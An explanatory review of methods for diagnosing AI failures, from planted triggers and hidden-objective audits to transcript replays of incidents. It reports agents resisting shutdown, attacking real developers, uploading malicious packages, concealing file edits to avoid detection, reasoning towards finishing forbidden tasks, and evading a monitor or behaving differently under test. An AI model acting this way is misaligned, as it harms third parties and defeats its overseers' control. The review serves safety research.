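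A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has access to its own internals, or because the training data showed it how it behaves. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama-3.1-8B. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself, so the researchers found no sign that the models used special access to their own internals.

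*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.907 on the main tests. Two larger models from other developers, trained on the same data, reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because this study tested the models on kinds of question that were not in their training, while Karvonen and colleagues tested on the same kinds. But GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without any of this training, so the two larger models' low scores may be due more to the models themselves, or to how they responded to the training, than to their lack of access to Qwen's internals.

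## Models with planted faults, where the right diagnosis is known

When researchers diagnose a failure from a real conversation, they can measure how an edit changes the error rate, but they have no known cause to check their diagnosis against. To create a fault with a known cause, they train a model to make a certain error whenever a certain trigger is present. They then ask people or programs that don't know the trigger to find it, and count correct diagnoses, missed ones and, if the scoring allows it, false ones.

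Researchers who plant a fault know only part of the right diagnosis. They know which inputs they linked to which error, because they made the training data, but not which neurons or features the training changed. They can therefore check whether the diagnosed trigger is correct, but they still need ablation, patching or steering to test a claim about how the trigger produces the error inside the model.

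### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. They altered or relabelled a few of the ImageNet photographs, then trained the model for two more passes over the whole set.

| Type of trigger | Example | How the researchers trained it in | How often the trigger caused the error |
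|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face makes any picture a "bullfrog" | Pasted the patch into 1 in 3,000 photographs and changed the label | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin makes any picture "ice cream" | Redrew 1 in 3,000 photographs in the style and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | Changed the label of photographs that already contained the object, about 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

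Half of the patches and styles each worked on only one class. For instance, a green star made the network label pictures of wallets as orangutans. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the star to other pictures without changing their labels. In total, the training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods that produce heatmaps. They gave each method photographs that contained a patch and checked how well the heatmap matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which highlights outlines and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, which makes it a simple input edit. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, by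 modest amounts, and four of those also work by changing the picture. Only one of the ten methods that rely on gradients (the rate at which the output would change if a pixel changed slightly) did better than the edge detector.

That test was easier than a real diagnosis, because someone looking for an unknown fault has no pictures that contain the trigger. The researchers then tested nine tools that construct pictures of possible triggers, including SNAFUE, the automated search for natural patches. For each tool, they showed a separate group of 100 people ten pictures per trigger and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but no tool worked for the style triggers.

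Tools that used the network's internals had no advantage. Casper and colleagues generated pictures that activated the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most supported the wrong class. People learned less from these than from pictures that directly activated the output for the wrong class. The researchers suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and that many of the neurons they displayed had little to do with the trigger.

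Choosing from eight options is also easier than forming a diagnosis from scratch. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to name four more triggers, all natural objects, without a list of options. Five entries made 20 guesses, and 15 were right. The two entries that named all four triggers had both compared the faulty network with a normal one, which is rarely possible with a natural failure.

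The entry that used SNAFUE guessed boxing gloves for the trigger that made the network answer "punching bag", but the actual trigger was a potted plant. The network may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, since ordinary photographs often show them together. The guess counts as false because the answer key lists only the planted fault, but it could be a correct diagnosis of a natural fault.

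### Cues that nobody suspected

People in the trigger survey knew there was something to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody has suggested a cause. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a cue to one class in each set, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

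They used an input edit to establish which models had the fault. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model did not place in the class associated with it, added the cue, and counted how many moved to that class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did. The normal models let them count false alarms.

On hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps from the faulty model matched the tag's position with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Heatmaps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. On dog images, the two models scored almost the same (0.71–0.88 for the faulty model and 0.73–0.81 for the normal one). A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had better evidence about their horse photographs because they cut the tag out and measured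 the effect.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about possible cues gave the faulty model a median of 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made them less confident, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's answer is to a concept that the user supplies, so it helps only when the user already suspects a particular concept.

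*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and argues that some explanations may reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about.

### The hidden-objective audit

Researchers began running similar tests on language models as blind audits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

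The teams' techniques included checking which SAE features were active and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else. The audit is good evidence that people can find a concealed objective, but with four teams and one model, the 75% success rate is very uncertain. A team also succeeded by naming the objective, even if it didn't find the features that produce the behaviour.

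Human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, which starts afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

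The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written conversations in which the model wrote the user's message | 53.2% |
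| Many automatically written openings that the model's answers had to start with | 51.6% |
| One of these three techniques, but writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Writing the beginning of the model's answer was the most effective way to uncover the fact.

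Tools that read or steer activations helped with some models. When the researchers had used descriptive documents and the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

These percentages aren't the share of diagnoses that are right, because a successful audit may include nine wrong guesses, which Sheshadri and colleagues don't penalise. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so an agent that always reports a fault never raises a false alarm. Including normal models, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show how often agents report a fault that isn't there.

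### From evidence to a diagnosis

AuditBench also showed that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could have the model continue a text, it never did so. The automatically written prompts probably helped so much because the agent didn't have to do this work itself.

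Some tools mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then investigated it. The summaries of earlier conversations had a similar effect. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of those agents used questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

Agents may also see the right evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. SAE features for competitive programming were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Recognising that a feature fits a known fault is much easier than working out the fault from the feature.

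In a more successful case, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 audits of one model with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Some of the features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. These suggested a topic to the agent, which then tested the idea by asking the model about AI policy. The success rate was higher still with two of the automated prompting tools, at 15 of 16.

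### Naming causes and predicting decisions

The task in AuditBench is to find what a model does wrong, whereas a failure diagnosis has to identify which property of the input causes the error. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing such diagnoses in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten details such as the car's colour and horsepower. Each model's decisions followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the details.

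An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool for reading the model's internals, and proposed a rule. The researchers scored the details it named by F1, which penalises both omissions and wrong guesses:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the details named by the agent that are in the rule, and recall is the share of the rule's details that the agent named. If a rule uses three details and the agent names all three plus three others, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. The researchers also used the proposed rule to predict 90 other decisions by the same model. The table covers the 240 models that they had not trained to explain themselves.

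| What the agent had besides ten decisions | F1 for the details named | Other decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| RelP, an improved gradient method | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Simple gradients | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| SAE features | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens (words read from the middle layers) | 62.1% | 74.6% |
| Circuit tracing | 60.2% | 73.3% |

Only the two gradient methods clearly helped, and they helped more with naming causes than with predicting decisions. For rules with four details, RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. To predict a decision, the agent needs the exact rule, including thresholds such as how much horsepower is enough. A diagnosis can therefore name the right cause and still be too vague to predict when the error will occur.

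Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. The logit lens gave high scores to certain details whether or not the model's rule used them, so its scores mostly reflected which features responded to the input, not which ones affected the answer. By contrast, more than half of the variation in RelP's scores depended on whether a detail was in the rule.

The models' own explanations helped only when they were true. An agent that read the explanations predicted 81.8% of decisions when the researchers had trained the models to explain their real rule, more than with any internal tool. It predicted 73.1% when they had trained the models to give a false rule, slightly fewer than with the ten decisions alone.

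### How the training affects the result

Planting a fault usually involves a lot of training on one narrow subject, which can make the fault unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with this kind of training, 20 of which they had trained. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens.

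That difference often revealed the subject of the training. One model had been trained to express a love of cats. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". An agent that had the differences and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject for 91% of them, while the best agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

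To test what the trace does, the researchers then replaced the model's activity along that direction with the original model's activity. The model became worse at predicting text like its training data, while two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests the models had learned to keep the training subject active all the time. An investigator can learn from such a trace what the training was about, but not what triggers the fault. Only 30% of the agent's answers were detailed enough to earn one of the top two grades.

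Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace in the model's activations, so a fault picked up during such training would probably be harder to read from them.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. This greatly weakened the trace in the models they tested, but those were all trained with descriptive documents, and the method seems less reliable elsewhere. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods for three harmless faults, such as mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. Mixing in the same amount of unrelated data made the fault harder to identify with an activation oracle in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made no real difference in four.

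Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same fault showed it about equally often. This matters because a more frequent fault is easier to notice with any tool. How the fault was planted still made a large difference. On average, an activation oracle led to the right answer in 41.1% of attempts on models trained directly to show the fault. This fell to 16.3% when the researchers trained a fresh model of another type on the first model's answers, and to 10.8% for models that acquired the fault during ordinary training, from partly rewritten data.

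These last models are probably the most realistic, since natural faults also arise during general training, but they had only about a billion parameters. The ranking of methods also changed with the fault and the type of model, so a tool's score on one set of planted faults may not hold for another.

Training can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. The original Pando models had lost some of their ability to chat, and much of their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from a normal model's. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens tended to help, so the lens's poor result in Pando may be partly due to damage to the models. This evidence is a correlation, however, and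 in the researchers' own models the relationship sometimes ran the other way.

### Planted and natural failures

Wang and colleagues also planted faults that look more like natural errors. They trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing a low dose for Asian patients. They tested each model on paired cases that differed only in the patient's description, to confirm that the description changed the model's answer. These models showed almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues had found, even when their training included no unrelated data.

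An agent saw ten biased answers from each of 163 models and then questioned the model. It did best at diagnosing bias about race and worst at diagnosing bias about age. Without internal tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. As in AuditBench, much of the useful evidence was in what the models wrote. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the results for age worse.

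This test starts from visible errors, as a failure diagnosis does. AuditBench's agent must instead discover that an error exists in a model trained to hide it. That is harder in some ways than explaining a known mistake, so neither its 35.5% figure nor its 58.0% figure estimates how often failure diagnoses are right.

Other differences also make planted faults easier to diagnose. Researchers usually plant one strong association, while a natural error may have several weak causes. They also have the original model, and Szablewski and colleagues found that tools generally worked best when they could compare the two models. Planted content often appears in the activations when nothing in the prompt explains it, such as cats when the prompt asks for a joke. In the natural failures that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the cause was already in the prompt, and reading the activations didn't improve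 predictions.

Success on a planted fault is therefore only modest evidence that a tool will explain natural ones. Failure is more informative, because a tool that can't find a strong, isolated fault is unlikely to find a weak one. This holds only if the training hasn't damaged the model and the tool fails across several training methods.

Paired cases like the medical ones could support a stricter test. An agent that attributed the failure to the patient's age would have to predict which answers change when only the age changes, and would lose points for predicted changes that don't occur. Researchers could then test the agent's claim about the model's internals by ablating the features it identified as the cause and comparing the result with ablating other equally active features.

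## Replayed incidents and investigations of frontier models

When an AI agent does something seriously harmful, people usually diagnose the cause as a belief or a motive, such as the model thinking its target was fake or wanting to avoid being shut down. Nobody planted these causes, so there is no known cause to check the diagnosis against. But if a model attacked someone because it believed the person was simulated, it would not have attacked had it believed the person was real. Researchers can test this by replaying the incident with different information, provided that the information changes what the model believes.

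### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models, while working through a list of maths problems, disabled a script that was about to shut them down. Some people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) considered another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The instructions asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which mattered more.

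Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions clarified that allowing it took priority over finishing their assigned problems. The shutdown was just as final after this clarification, so a model that was mainly trying to survive should have kept resisting. This is good evidence that the conflict between instructions was necessary for the resistance in this setting.

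This evidence doesn't rule out a weak motive for self-preservation that a clear instruction can override. A direct test would keep the instructions the same and change the consequences of shutdown for the model. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), found that resistance depended on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation. Some models also resisted despite explicit instructions not to interfere, so unclear instructions don't explain every case.

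### The attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a security exercise in which they had to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network. AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, the agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

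Even Mythos 5 behaved this way in only nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the exercise, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas". The obvious diagnosis is that it mistook them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the most serious run in four steps:

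1. Take the model's summary of its work from just before a key step in the attack. Models write such summaries in long tasks, because they can't keep the whole history in view.
2. Replace wording that describes real people as simulated with neutral wording.
3. Add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer is a real person outside the exercise and that the model is on the real internet. Some of these edits remove details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation.
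4. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model writes the responses from websites and tools, so that nothing reaches the internet. Separately, ask the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it is within the scope of the exercise.

The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. From about four clarifications on, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But the attack rate didn't change, and with all 16 the model continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", where they repeated that the targets were real and told the model to leave them alone. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

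A result of 25 out of 25 rules out a large effect but not a small one. If the clarifications stopped the attack in 11% of cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 25 replays. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of those replays may have been less serious than the original.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Result of the replay |
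|---|---|---|
| The model lacked evidence that the maintainer was real | Clarifications reduce attacks | No reduction |
| Its own notes misled it by calling people "personas" | Neutral wording reduces attacks | Attacks continued with neutral wording |
| It reasons towards conclusions that let it finish the task | Clarifications do little, and its bad arguments favour continuing | As predicted |
| Alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as intended, affects its answers more than its actions in long tasks | Clarifications change answers but not attacks | As predicted |
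| It tends to continue whatever it has started | A recent instruction works better than an older one | Not tested |

The replay is therefore evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake that better information would have corrected. It does not rule out the last three explanations, which may all be partly right.

It is also consistent with a persistent false belief. The clarifications changed the model's answers when it was asked, but may not have changed what it relied on during the attack. In the invented example, this would be like rewriting the price and finding the date feature as active as before. In a related experiment, the researchers told each model to investigate whether the maintainer was real before giving a conclusion. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the person was real.

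The models' answers also depend on which question they are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

### Evidence for motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that Mythos 5 reasons towards conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project included instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models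 did, so poor reasoning ability is an unlikely explanation.

But security exercises usually are simulated, and a model that assumes this would make errors in the same direction. An exercise in which only real targets counted could distinguish the two explanations, because a model whose reasoning is biased towards finishing its task should lean towards believing that the targets are real.

Another result is harder to explain by a fixed assumption. As the attack went on in replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 more often described the maintainer as simulated. A second model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those replays. In 18 of 25 cases, it judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in one case that it pointed towards a link.

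The researchers suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning because it led to finished tasks. They call their evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### Replays of Anthropic's own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published similar experiments on incidents from its own security exercises. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In another, an internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' systems. In a third, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The instructions in all three said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

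Anthropic's researchers edited the transcripts at chosen points, let the model continue, and measured what it did.

| Model | Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | About 45% acted outside the exercise | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's scope, as the latest message | 0% stopped | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 0% stopped | 40% stopped |
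| Research model | Its reasoning starts by stating that the situation is real | 5.5% stopped | 100% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is years old | 69% acted on the real target | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target system that access is not permitted | 69% acted on the real target | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note in the user's message prohibiting access | 69% acted on the real target | 0% |

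The first row resembles AISI's result. When there were signs of a real system, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its actions hardly changed. They did change when a line in a tool's output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

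The two reminder rows support the idea that the model tends to continue what it has started, since the same reminder had less effect after three more turns. This might partly explain AISI's result, because the clarifications were in a summary that the model read before up to 50 turns of work. But the "DO NOT ATTACK" section was in the same summary and stopped 22 of 25 attacks, so the number of intervening turns can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 also seems to respond more to a direct prohibition than to facts from which it would have to infer one.

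The tests of Opus 4.7 are the cleanest because they separate the effects of two beliefs. When asked, the model usually said that the company was real and that it had permission to attack. If it acted because it thought it had permission, more evidence that the company was real should make no difference, while evidence that access was forbidden should stop it. The results roughly matched this prediction. The company record, added as evidence that the company was real, also serves as a matched control for the effect of adding information to the transcript. However, a notice forbidding access is also an instruction, so the model might have obeyed it without ever having held a belief about permission.

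Anthropic changed the research model's stated belief directly by writing the opening of its reasoning. The model stopped in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, 100% when the opening stated that the situation was real, and 0% when it stated that the internet was simulated. What the model writes about its situation can therefore determine what it does next. This doesn't show that the model would have reached the right conclusion unaided.

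### What a replay can settle

A replay can show whether adding a particular piece of information at a particular point changes what a model does. It can also show how typical the original run was. In the real incident, the research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

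A replay gives little evidence about what happened before its starting point. AISI's replay begins after Mythos 5 had chosen the maintainer as a target and taken its first steps against the project. It tests why the model continued, but the model may have started for different reasons.

A replay is also simulated, so a model that wrongly called its environment simulated during the incident is right to say so in the replay. In 9% of AISI's replays, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its tools' responses were simulated, which was probably too rare to determine the result. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected a simulation far more often.

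Editing transcripts can also diagnose the failures of monitoring systems. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When only Mythos 5's written reasoning was removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In the research model's case, removing the reasoning lowered the flagging rate, because the monitor had relied on the model's own admission of harm.

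### Claims about what Mythos 5 believed

Early accounts of the PyPI incident treated the model's stated belief as the cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic had made a similar claim in July, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said. AISI was more cautious from the start. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its researchers as saying they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

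Anthropic supports the change of view partly by comparing the model's conclusions during the incident with those of fresh copies of Mythos 5. The fresh copies saw each tool output from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. But the fresh copies lacked the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to suspect a simulation. A better matched control would show each output together with the original instructions.

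The model's answers were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At least some of these answers can't be accurate reports of a stable belief.

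Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the models' behaviour, written reasoning and answers rather than on readings of activations. Anthropic read activations for its own incidents using two tools, an NLA and the template lens. The NLA describes activations in words, while the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

The template lens and the NLA descriptions both gave slight signs that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts when it called its environment simulated. The template lens found words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model said this, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model explicitly called its environment simulated during 234 actions, and the NLA descriptions for 44 of them (19%) suggested that the environment was real.

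Anthropic rightly called these results inconclusive. NLA descriptions can include false claims, and in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, readings of activations did not help predict the effects of edits. Some descriptions described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for carrying on, and Anthropic points out that the descriptions may simply reflect that text.

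Anthropic also compared answers from the research model. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a target it knew was real, but in 210 of those it continued with the task anyway. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison group was only the other 15 answers, the difference means little, because a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signs in 15 answers about half the time.

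Anthropic tested its explanations by editing transcripts and did not edit activations. The replays therefore support the claim that signs of a real system barely affected Mythos 5's behaviour, but no intervention supports the claim that the model privately doubted that it was in a simulation. To test the second claim, researchers could strengthen the suspected representation of a real environment and see whether this makes the model stop attacking more often than strengthening unrelated features by the same amount does.

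The same caution applies to Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which the model gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the traces, calling this harmless tidying. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". These readings suggest that the model represented its action as concealment, but they don't establish that this representation caused the action. If it did, suppressing the concealment features should make the model leave the traces in place or report them.

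### Whether newer models behave better or notice the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises that resemble the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models may have better values, or they may have realised they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

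Anthropic gives more credit to training. It found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may account for some of the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

The rates vary with the test. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the model that ran its exercises tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model had treated the systems or the people as fake in its reasoning, but this association doesn't show that the belief caused the harm.

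Anthropic had already tried a more direct experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often said that it seemed to be in a test. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model in 2025, researchers identified internal representations related to being tested. They used steering to suppress these while the model went through scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. The model mentioned being tested less often, and in some scenarios it misbehaved more. Suppressing random features as a control generally had less effect. Some of the model's good behaviour in those scenarios therefore depended on the suppressed representations.

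Those representations may not have been specific to being tested. Some seemed to concern fake or suspicious content in general, and a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might misbehave for that reason alone. Suppressing random features can't control for this. A closer control would be to suppress features for general caution, or to repeat the experiment in scenarios with no signs of being a test. Strong steering can also push activations outside their normal range, so the researchers would need to check that the model remained competent at ordinary tasks.

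With those controls, the same experiment could help explain why Opus 5.5 didn't attack. If it began to attack when researchers suppressed its representations of being tested, its record in AISI's exercises would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. If it still refused, and the suppression had clearly reduced its suspicion of a test, better training would be the more likely explanation.
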